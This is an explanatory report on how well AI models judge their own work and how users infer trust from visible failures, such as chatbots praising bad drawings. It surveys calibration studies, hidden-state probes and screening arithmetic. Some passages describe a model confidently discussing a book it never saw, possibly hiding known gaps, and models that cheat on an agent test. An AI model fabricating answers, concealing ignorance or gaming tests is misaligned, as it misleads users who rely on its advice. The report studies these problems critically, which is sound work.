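Splitting the score by itself brought almost no improvement. The model improved when it also got feedback on how well it had seen the picture.

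The full method's calibration carried over to most other visual tests. Its training problems came from one collection, and its ECE on other problems from that collection was 0.03. On six sets of mathematics problems with diagrams, ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. Calibration carried over least to MMMU-Pro, which required knowledge of the broadest range of academic subjects, and ECE there was 0.34.

The visual and reasoning confidence scores often disagreed after training. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. This could mean that seeing and reasoning involve different kinds of uncertainty, but training also gave the two scores different targets, so some disagreement was to be expected.

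When the researchers removed the pictures from one set of problems, the untrained model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%, while the trained model's fell from 83% to 22%. Training had evidently made the model's confidence more sensitive to a missing picture. Its confidence may still not reflect a bad description, since Yang and colleagues found that it depended less on the description than on any other part of the model's work.

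All these tests involved pictures, so they don't show whether learning to judge what it sees changes a model's confidence in a text answer.

### From pictures to text and back

A model that is well calibrated on questions about photographs can become poorly calibrated when text descriptions replace the photographs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested LLaVA 1.5, an early vision-language model built from the text-only model Vicuna. With photographs, it answered 88% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09. When they replaced each photograph with a detailed description written by LLaVA itself, accuracy fell to 72% and the ECE rose to 0.25.

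Lost detail explains only part of this. When the researchers gave each description to an image generator and showed LLaVA the resulting picture instead of the text, the ECE fell to 0.15 and accuracy recovered to 84%, although the generator's only information about the original photograph came from the description.

LLaVA did worse still on general-knowledge and science questions written without pictures. It got 40% right with an ECE of 0.42, while Vicuna got 54% right with an ECE of 0.20. Someone who had tested LLaVA only on photographs would have trusted its text answers far too much. In the visual experiments of Xuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL was much better calibrated on text than on pictures, so the opposite mistake was possible.

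The problem may be much smaller in newer models. On the same kind of text questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the text-only Qwen2.5 7B. Even this difference may have nothing to do with vision. Only the vision model had been through post-training, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training alone tends to make calibration worse.

Kim and colleagues also used 2,000 text questions to train an add-on for LLaVA. The add-on uses a text question to produce the kind of internal signal a picture would supply. On eight other text tests, the average ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.13, so the remedy carried over to new tasks. However, accuracy on those tests also rose, from 49% to 66%. If LLaVA was overconfident throughout, that rise accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in ECE.

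*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) tests transfer between pictures and text more directly. It trained a small model to estimate how likely a claim was, given a text, a sound recording or a video. The model judged evidence rather than its own answers, but both tasks require it to put a number on its uncertainty. The table shows the typical difference, in percentage points, between its estimates and people's.

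| | Tested on text | Tested on video |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text only | 22 | 40 |
| Trained on video only | 32 | 36 |
| Trained on text, sound and video | 24 | 28 |

A larger model from the same family, without this training, was off by 34 points on text and 38 on video. Training on text therefore seems not to have improved the estimates for video, and training on video seems to have improved those for text only a little, although the comparison is rough because the models differ in size. Training on all three kinds of evidence produced much better estimates for video than training on video alone. This suggests that the tasks share something a model can learn, though the video test covered only ten topics.

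### Probes of a model's internal activity

All these experiments depend on the confidence that a model expresses or the probabilities it produces. Researchers can also look for signs of correctness inside the model. As it processes text, a model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers and predicts whether the model's answer is right. In the usual form, described in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), researchers collect answers already marked right or wrong and fit a weight for each number:

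$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Probes can work well within one task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would solve each of 444 programming problems. The probe used 2,560 numbers from the model's hidden states, taken before the model had written any code, and achieved an AUROC of 0.88. Predicting from problem length alone achieved 0.66.

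A probe may succeed by detecting which questions look hard, even if the model has no private knowledge of its errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on partial answers, after the model had written 48 tokens (words or parts of words) but had not yet stated its conclusion. A probe of the model's internal numbers had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text. But across different questions, the probe did no better than a language model trained to read the visible text.

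If models had the same internal marker of correctness for every subject, a probe that found it on one task should work on others. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold*, using 11 small and medium-sized models and five sets of text questions. They cite Orgad and colleagues as showing that models encode more about truthfulness than they express. Their own probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on TruthfulQA, where the researchers supplied right and wrong answers for the models to read.

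Probes trained on a single set mostly failed on the others, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. When Cho and colleagues trained a single probe on several sets together, AUROCs rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

One interpretation is that these models have a common marker of correctness, but a probe trained on one subject picks up clues specific to that subject. Finding the marker would then require graded answers from several subjects. A user who can only check drawings has neither those answers nor access to a commercial chatbot's internal numbers.

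*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL models the same kind of puzzle as an image of a grid and as text. In each puzzle, only one combination of the listed candidates satisfied all the conditions. On the text version, probes that predicted whether the model would find this combination had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60, while probes that predicted whether a particular candidate belonged to it had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75. The models' internal activity therefore held more information about parts of the solution than about whether the model would find all of it. The researchers trained and tested their probes separately on images and on text, so the results don't show whether a probe trained to predict failures on one would also predict them on the other.

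## Experiments on what people infer from visible failures

Chatbot users see a few answers, some of them plainly wrong, and judge from those what else the chatbot can do. Researchers have measured how people do this, mostly by showing them an AI's errors without the AI's assessment of its own work. The results are therefore better evidence about how an AI's bad drawing affects trust than about how trust changes when the AI praises that drawing.

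### Judging AI as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, which they call human projection. In their model, an observer believes that whoever attempts a task has a single level of ability. The chance of success rises with that ability and falls with the task's difficulty.

Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be either gives the student a 40% chance of getting a hard question right. If the student then fails a different hard question, the estimate falls to 33%. If the student instead fails an easy one, it falls to 24%, because strong students almost never fail easy questions.

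This reasoning works for AI only if AI finds the same questions easy. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people assume a task has for AI as

$$\tilde{\delta}_{\text{AI}} = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

where *δ* is difficulty and *λ* is the degree of projection. Someone with a *λ* of 0 knows what is hard for the AI, and someone with a *λ* of 1 assumes it is whatever is hard for people.

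To test the model, they gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a group of online participants 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and its accuracy was unrelated to difficulty. It failed about as often on questions that nearly everyone got right as on questions that most people got wrong.

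Another 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT had answered questions correctly. Their average estimate, 80%, was close to the truth, but they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. For every 10-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, their estimates fell by about 3 points. A separate group made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell by nearly 7 points. Among the most optimistic tenth of this second group, however, estimates fell by only about 3.5 points. The gap may therefore arise at least partly because people believe ChatGPT is better at mathematics than most people.

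The researchers then had participants estimate the chance of success on one hard question, see a result on a different question, and revise their estimate. The table gives the average sizes of these revisions in percentage points, calculated from the published regressions.

| | ChatGPT | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall when the failure was on an easy question, not a hard one | 5 | 11 |
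| Extra rise when the success was on a hard question, not an easy one | 13 | 16 |

A failure on an easy question made people more doubtful about a hard one, but the additional effect was modest. A success on a hard question had a larger effect. A user who has seen a chatbot botch a drawing and explain quantum mechanics may therefore trust it too much rather than too little. But every question was about mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a failure in one field affects trust in another.

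Projection can persist after a lot of experience. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether each attempt succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easier and the harder problems, while people solved 78% of the easier ones and 23% of the harder ones. Participants then decided who should solve a final 20 problems, ten easier and ten harder. Using the AI only for the harder ones would give an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from using it for all 20.

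For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and for the rest it was a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those given the black box were also less likely to use it for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people found hard.

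### Silly answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already checked. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives a sound answer to a question the user didn't ask.

The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other. For example, when two users asked which car seat to buy, one got advice on where in the car to install a seat, and the other got advice on baby food brands. Parents rated the answers to confirm that the two in each pair were equally unhelpful.

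They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half the parents saw the reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable misunderstandings caused an 80% larger drop in the share of questions that parents expected Dewey to answer correctly, and a 75% larger drop in trust. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the unreasonable misunderstandings chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

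Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the sillier errors. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, and it measures similarity between questions differently than a person does. But they don't call projection irrational, since someone who knows little about an AI may have no better starting point than what they know about people. The experiment involved only one chatbot, so sillier errors might still be a sign that one chatbot is worse than another, which would matter to a user choosing between them.

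### Which failures people generalize from

People treat a failure as relevant to some tasks but not others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. Their term for the rule that turns an observed answer into a new expectation is the "human generalization function". They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and logic puzzles.

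With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT's predictions suggest that people react more to failures than to successes. The average predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would change them. In another, a right answer about a television comedy had no bearing on expectations about arithmetic.

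A drawing of a bicycle with a detached wheel might therefore lower trust in tax advice if users think anyone competent could draw a bicycle, or have no effect if they think drawing and tax law are unrelated. The data can't show which, because none of the questions involved drawing. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites other research in which users of multi-purpose AI revised their expectations only cautiously from one task to the next. Specialists may also infer one ability from another. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers can be misled into expecting that a model able to define a metaphor will also recognize one.

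Generalizing in this way can make a more capable model less useful. Imagine one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the second see it succeed at advanced calculus and trust it with basic calculus too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

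Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in eight models. If *b* is a person's estimated chance that an answer is right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer scores

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

They then divided by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. The weight *α* reflects how serious mistakes are. A weight of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and a weight of 99 suits someone who insists on 99%. The table shows five of the models.

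| | Used above 50% | Used above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The reversal is very small, though. At a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. The figures imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% or 63% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions and used BERT's estimates of what people would believe, so a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that people would have been about equally confident in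 the wrong answers of a strong model and a weak one.

All these models are old, and a published repeat with newer ones is hard to find. Newer models make fewer basic mistakes in text, which may have changed what people see and how they react to it. ChatGPT 3.5 failed about as often on easy mathematics as on hard mathematics, but its successors may not.

### Easy errors and trust in a tool

Research on trust after easy errors began well before chatbots. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In another, it erred only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

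In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first of these experiments, a visible failure clearly misled people. Those whose aid missed only easy targets trusted it less on difficult ones than people whose aid did miss difficult targets, even though their aid was most reliable where they most needed help. However, the aid did only one kind of search throughout, and going from an AI's drawing to its work on tax law is a much bigger step.

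*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less effect in an experiment with AI-made diagrams. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw simple flow diagrams, and planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants could compare each diagram with a sketch of what it should look like. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

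More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI reacted more strongly to these easy errors.

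This result contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems to. A person who cares only about average winnings should bid half a cent for each percentage point of expected success. At that rate, the margin of error runs from roughly 2 points in the other direction to 6 points in the predicted one, which includes the 5-point effect of easy failures in the mathematics experiment. Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see what it is. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, which would have helped them spot a pattern that a user couldn't learn from one bad drawing.

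### Trusting answers that sound sure

When users can't check an answer, they may rely on how it is worded. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages, and each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language.

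On average, people relied on replies with confident openings about 65% of the time. Separately, the researchers asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and to word their answers to show how sure they were, then counted how many confident answers were wrong.

| | Confident openings people relied on | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Llama 3.1 8B's confident answers that were wrong |
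|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

Multiplying the first figure by one of the others gives an estimate of how often people would rely on a wrong answer when a model sounds sure. The estimate ranges from 7% for GPT-4o in English to 55% for Llama in Japanese. It is rough because the participants and the models had different questions, and because the participants never saw an answer that might have struck them as implausible.

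The models hedged more in Japanese, but this helped less than one might hope because people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatically confident ones. People can therefore believe a chatbot's tax advice simply because it is stated without hedges.

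Experience may not correct this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from AI models over repeated conversations. People learned which models to trust only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right.

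A user can see at once that a wheel in a chatbot's drawing is detached, but may not find out for years that its tax advice was wrong. So the only chatbot errors a user knows about could be in visible work like drawings, even if they mostly ask for other things.

### Bad work with false praise

In nearly all these experiments, people learned that an AI had failed but not how it rated its own work. A chatbot that praises its own bad drawing shows users both that it draws badly and that its ratings of its work can be badly wrong. The praise seems more relevant to tax advice, where the user has little to go on except the chatbot's apparent confidence. How much the praise should lower a user's trust depends on how well a model's misjudgment of its work on one task predicts misjudgment on others.

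Projection could also make a chatbot's false praise of its own drawing look worse than it is. An adult who calls a mangled drawing of a bicycle accurate must be joking, lying or unable to see, and most people would hesitate to take that person's advice on anything. But a chatbot that wrote the drawing as code may never have seen the picture. People who assume that what is easy for them to judge is also easy for AI will miss that explanation.

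Some experiments have tested how people react to misplaced confidence, though not with drawings. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI's answers were right after seeing its stated confidence. Just a few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. Right answers given with low confidence also did harm, but of a different kind.

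In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants received support meant to help them notice when an AI's confidence was unreliable. Their trust in an overconfident AI's confidence scores averaged 4.18, compared with 4.92 without the support. Trust in an underconfident AI was also lower with the support, at 4.26 compared with 4.91, as was trust in its overall ability. If people react to drawings in the same way, a chatbot that underrates its own good drawing could also lose their trust.

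*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when the explanation only supported the AI's answer and lowest when it gave points for and against the answer. A chatbot that lists the faults in its tax advice may therefore help users more than one that only defends it, provided the faults are real.

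The closest test of a false self-assessment about visible work is *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), in which 54 people each completed six shape puzzles with a robot arm. The arm failed on three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Afterwards, it ignored the failure, said something might have gone wrong, or explained exactly what had happened. When it explained a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the mistake.

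People trusted the robot more when it acknowledged misplacing or dropping a piece than when it ignored the mistake. A vague acknowledgment raised trust about as much as an exact one, with no statistically significant difference, although only the exact one came with a repair. When the robot froze, acknowledging it made no detectable difference to trust.

This suggests that people react to an AI's apparent awareness of a failure as well as to the failure itself. But the robot apologized whenever it acknowledged a mistake, so the apology could explain the result. When it ignored a mistake, it just carried on, without claiming to have done well. Participants rated qualities such as the robot's reliability, skill and intelligence, but not how well it would do at any other task.

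No published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot's praise for its own bad drawing changes people's trust in its expert advice. Such a test could show three groups the same badly drawn bicycle, with the chatbot praising it, listing its faults without an apology, or making no comment. Participants would then estimate the chance that the chatbot's answer to a tax question was right. Three other groups would see a well-drawn bicycle under the same three conditions, to show whether people react to praise in general or only to praise they can see is false.

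## Can a non-expert use visible tasks as a test of trust?

Many people lower their trust in an AI after watching it fail at something easy. Whether they should is a version of an older problem in philosophy about how a non-expert can tell which experts to trust. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and can't check what either says. He thought the novice's best evidence might be the experts' track records.

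Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's latest claim may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a claim that is out of a novice's reach at one time can be easy to check at another. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to tell. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know which repair will start a dead car can tell whether it starts afterward. Someone who keeps getting such answers right, when many wrong answers were possible, is probably not guessing. The novice can infer that this person has special knowledge and methods, and so has a reason to believe their next claim on the same subject.

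A chatbot user could keep this kind of record for tax advice by noting whether the tax office accepted a form or whether a refund matched the chatbot's prediction. The results would arrive slowly, and some errors would never be discovered. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, an accepted form doesn't show that the chatbot found every deduction.

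### From one subject to another

Goldman's argument assumes that the claims a novice has checked draw on much the same knowledge as the ones they haven't. Predicting one eclipse takes the same astronomy as predicting the next, but drawing a bicycle takes almost none of the knowledge needed to give tax advice. Goldman therefore discusses track records within a single field.

Self-assessment might link visible tasks to expert ones even though knowledge doesn't. A chatbot's claim that its drawing is accurate and its claim to be 90% sure of a tax deadline are both assessments of its own work, but most people can check only the first. If one mechanism produced both, the chatbot's record of judging its drawings would be evidence about how well it judges its tax answers. Goldman's argument would therefore apply to drawings and tax advice only if something like a general overconfidence factor exists.

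Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) makes a similar inference about people. It suggests, half seriously, choosing an economist who believed that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when that view was unpopular and evidence had not yet made it likely. The reasoning is that anyone good at sorting through conflicting claims about archaeology should also be good at it in economics.

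A more cautious way to connect two fields is to check whether one relies on the other. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, points out that a layperson can't judge particle physics but can see that nuclear reactors work. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, so their success is indirect evidence for it. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can apply and no link of this kind to a field that has one. Tax law isn't an island, because its results eventually reach ordinary people. But a drawing of a bicycle doesn't provide indirect evidence about tax law, because drawing one doesn't rely on it.

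Levy doubts that novices can make these connections on their own, because judging whether a skill carries over from one field to another takes expertise. A published measurement of the link would help, but a user who relied on it would be trusting the researchers who made it. Levy would accept that, because he thinks people can use such criteria to extend trust they already have, though not to create it from nothing.

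### The drawing as a screening test

Testing a chatbot on drawings resembles medical screening, in which doctors use a cheap test to estimate the chance of a condition that is expensive to diagnose. Here, the condition is severe overconfidence on expert work, and a model fails the test if it praises a plainly bad drawing.

Suppose that 30% of models are badly overconfident on expert work, that 80% of those fail the visual test, and that 60% of the other models fail it too. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are badly overconfident, and 240 of them fail. Of the other 700, 420 fail. The chance that a model which fails is badly overconfident is therefore

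$$P(\text{overconfident} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.24}{0.66} \approx 0.36$$

Failing raises the chance that a model is badly overconfident from 30% to 36%. Of the 340 models that pass, 60 are badly overconfident, so passing lowers the chance to 18%.

The effect of a failure depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, which is only 1.33 in this example. The table shows what happens when nearly every model fails the test or nearly every model passes.

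| Failure rate of badly overconfident models | Failure rate of other models | Share of all models that fail | Chance of bad overconfidence after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 66% | 36% | 18% |
| 95% | 90% | 92% | 31% | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 46% | 29% |

If nearly every model fails, a failure moves the estimate by only about a point. A pass would be much more informative, but fewer than one model in ten passes. If nearly every model passes, a failure would be more informative, but the user will usually see a pass, which barely changes the estimate. Janelle Shane's 2023 tests are an example of the first case. All three of her chatbots overrated bad drawings, so a user couldn't have used that failure to choose between them.

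The first row probably overstates how informative the test is. If both kinds of overconfidence follow normal curves, failure rates of 80% and 60% imply a correlation of about 0.34 between them, but the comparisons of text tasks earlier in this report suggested a correlation nearer 0.2. With a correlation of 0.22 and the same share of models failing, a failure would raise the chance to 34% and a pass would lower it to 22%.

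Repeating the test helps only if the results are separate pieces of evidence. Three failures in a row would raise the chance from 30% to 50% if, for any given kind of model, each failure were independent of the others. But if a model overrates all three drawings because it can't see any of them, the second and third failures add no evidence, and the chance stays at the 36% reached after the first.

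### What would make the test valid

To measure the two failure rates, someone would have to test many models on drawings and have experts grade the same models' work. A study would need about 80 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% by the usual statistical standard. Many of those models would be closely related and come from the same few companies, and the results might not hold for the next generation.

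The two tasks should also be about equally difficult for the model. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only extremely hard questions may have a worse record than a less able colleague. The hard-easy effect causes the same problem with chatbots. A model can look badly overconfident on drawings and well calibrated on tax questions just because drawing is harder for it. A tester could correct for this by choosing drawings and tax questions that models get right equally often, but would need an expert's grades to identify the tax questions.

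A tester should also ask for self-assessments in the same form, requesting the probability that a specific statement is true both times rather than comparing a rating out of 10 with a percentage. Both requests should come at the same stage of the work. Even then, a model might oversell long pieces of expert work in ways it couldn't oversell a single picture.

Finally, companies must not have trained their models for the test. Willison (2025) argues in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that he would catch a company that trained for his prompt, because its drawings of other animals on other vehicles would look worse. Dylan Castillo tested this idea with 48 combinations. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd, and after Castillo adjusted for how hard each combination was to draw, no model did significantly better on it than expected. The margins of error were about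 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so he could have missed a modest advantage.

Castillo also points out a larger gap. The experiment can't detect whether a company has trained its model to draw better in general, which he says Google does openly, because all 48 combinations improve together. This training isn't dishonest, but it makes drawings a worse proxy just as much as cheating would, since the drawings improve and the tax advice doesn't.

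### When companies fix a famous failure

In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026), Willison writes that since October 2024, the models that drew better pelicans on bicycles had mostly been the more useful ones. In April 2026, however, he preferred the pelican drawn by a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, running on his laptop, to the one drawn by Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. Opus got the shape of the bicycle frame wrong, and did so again at its highest thinking setting. Willison became slightly suspicious and asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle, a prompt he had kept in reserve, but he preferred Qwen's drawing again. He still very much doubted that Qwen was the more powerful or useful model.

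He was comparing the quality of a few drawings, not the models' assessments of them. A link between self-assessments could disappear even more easily. A company embarrassed by jokes about its chatbot's drawings could train it to add "I can't see this picture, so it may contain mistakes" to every one. The chatbot would then pass the visual test, but its confidence in its tax advice might not change.

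A fix like this weakens a pass as evidence more than it weakens a failure. Suppose companies fix half of the 660 models that fail, out of the original 1,000, without regard to how the models behave on expert work. Of the 330 that still fail, 120 are badly overconfident, which is 36%, the same as before. But 180 of the 670 that now pass are badly overconfident, so the chance of bad overconfidence after a pass rises from 18% to 27%, close to the 30% the user started with.

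In practice, the fixes might not be random. If careful companies fixed both drawings and expert work, a remaining failure in drawing would be a stronger warning about expert work. The warning would be weaker if the companies that fixed the drawings cared mainly about appearances.

### Warning and reassurance

A user might treat a failure as a warning without treating a pass as reassurance. Suppose one person would see an accountant if the chance of bad overconfidence were above a third. Before the test, at 30%, they would rely on the chatbot. A failure would raise the chance to 36%, so they would see an accountant. If the warning was false, they would lose the fee. Another person would see an accountant at anything above 25%. A failure wouldn't change this person's plans, but a pass would lower the chance to 18%, so they would rely on the chatbot. If the pass was misleading, they could lose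 much more than a fee, and they might not find out for years.

There is therefore a better case for treating a failure as a warning than for treating a pass as reassurance, even though a pass moves the estimate further in the original example. A company has an obvious reason to make its model pass a well-known test and no reason to make it fail. But a warning is useful only if the user has a better alternative. A user who drops one chatbot after a bad drawing and picks another without testing it lowers the chance of bad overconfidence only from 36% back to 30%, which is hardly worth the trouble.

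### Questions only the tester can answer

A layperson can also test a chatbot by asking a question whose answer only the tester can look up. In 2026, one tester did this with a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The book had a print run of 2,000 copies and apparently no digital version, and the tester found no leading model that could access the text. The tester asked GPT-5.6 Sol what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing ability.

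At every reasoning setting, the model discussed the description without saying that it couldn't see the book. At the highest setting, it found Fry's name in his school's cricket records, concluded that the book slightly exaggerated his talent, and attributed this to the author's admiration for him. According to the tester, almost everything it said about the passage was wrong. The tester then repeated the question, asking the model to be humble and avoid unsupported claims. The model then said at only one setting that it had no access to the text. At the others, it mostly made its language more tentative.

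This test has some advantages over a drawing. It takes no expertise, poor vision can't cause a failure, and the question looks much more like a request for advice. The right response is also clear, since a model that hasn't read a book should say so. In the comparison of 20 models, those that invented more answers to impossible questions also tended to cheat more on one test of agents, which is a little evidence of a link with behavior that is harder to check.

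The test's results are still limited. They come from one question to one model, and the tester kept the details of the errors private to reuse the question, so nobody else can check the grading. The prompt also implied that the model knew the book, which may have encouraged it to answer as if it did. The model failed at every setting, so nearly all models may fail the test. The test measures whether a model admits to having no information, but a user with a tax question often needs to know how reliable the model is when it has some.

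The tester also recognized two explanations for the result. The model may fail to detect gaps in its knowledge, or training may have taught it to hide gaps it does detect. A user would get a misleading answer either way, but only the first explanation involves misjudgment. Anyone can write a new question of this kind from an old club newsletter or a local history. The question should concern something the model might have read, because one about private details, such as the contents of the tester's kitchen drawer, would be too easy to decline.

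### Ten answers graded by an expert

The most direct alternative is to pay a specialist to grade a few of the chatbot's answers on the subject that matters. Even ten answers can be informative. Suppose every model states 90% confidence in its tax answers, but badly overconfident models are right 70% of the time and the others are right 90% of the time. An accountant marks ten answers, and a model fails if seven or fewer are right. A badly overconfident model would fail 62% of the time, and a well-calibrated one would fail 7% of the time.

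If 30% of models are badly overconfident, as before, failing this test raises the chance that a model is one of them to 79%, compared with 36% for the drawing test. Passing lowers it to 15%, compared with 18%. The two tests differ much more when a model fails than when it passes. Ten answers are too few to offer much reassurance, since a model that is right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right in one test out of twenty.

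These figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment, and they assume the accountant's verdicts are correct. The ten questions should also be a fair sample of what the user plans to ask, because a chatbot that does well on common deductions may do badly on foreign income. But the test measures the chatbot's overconfidence on tax questions directly, so it doesn't depend on any link between drawing and tax law.

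### Contradictions

Someone who can't pay an expert can look for contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 openly available models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and an observer can see this without knowing which number is larger. A user could ask in one chat whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and in another whether the landlord must return it. If the chatbot says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong.

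However, a model can also be consistent by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Gorbett and colleagues looked at false claims that two models had both accepted. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors. The rest looked the same as agreement on the truth. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently would rarely contradict itself, whatever its accuracy, so this test too can lose its value once companies train for it.

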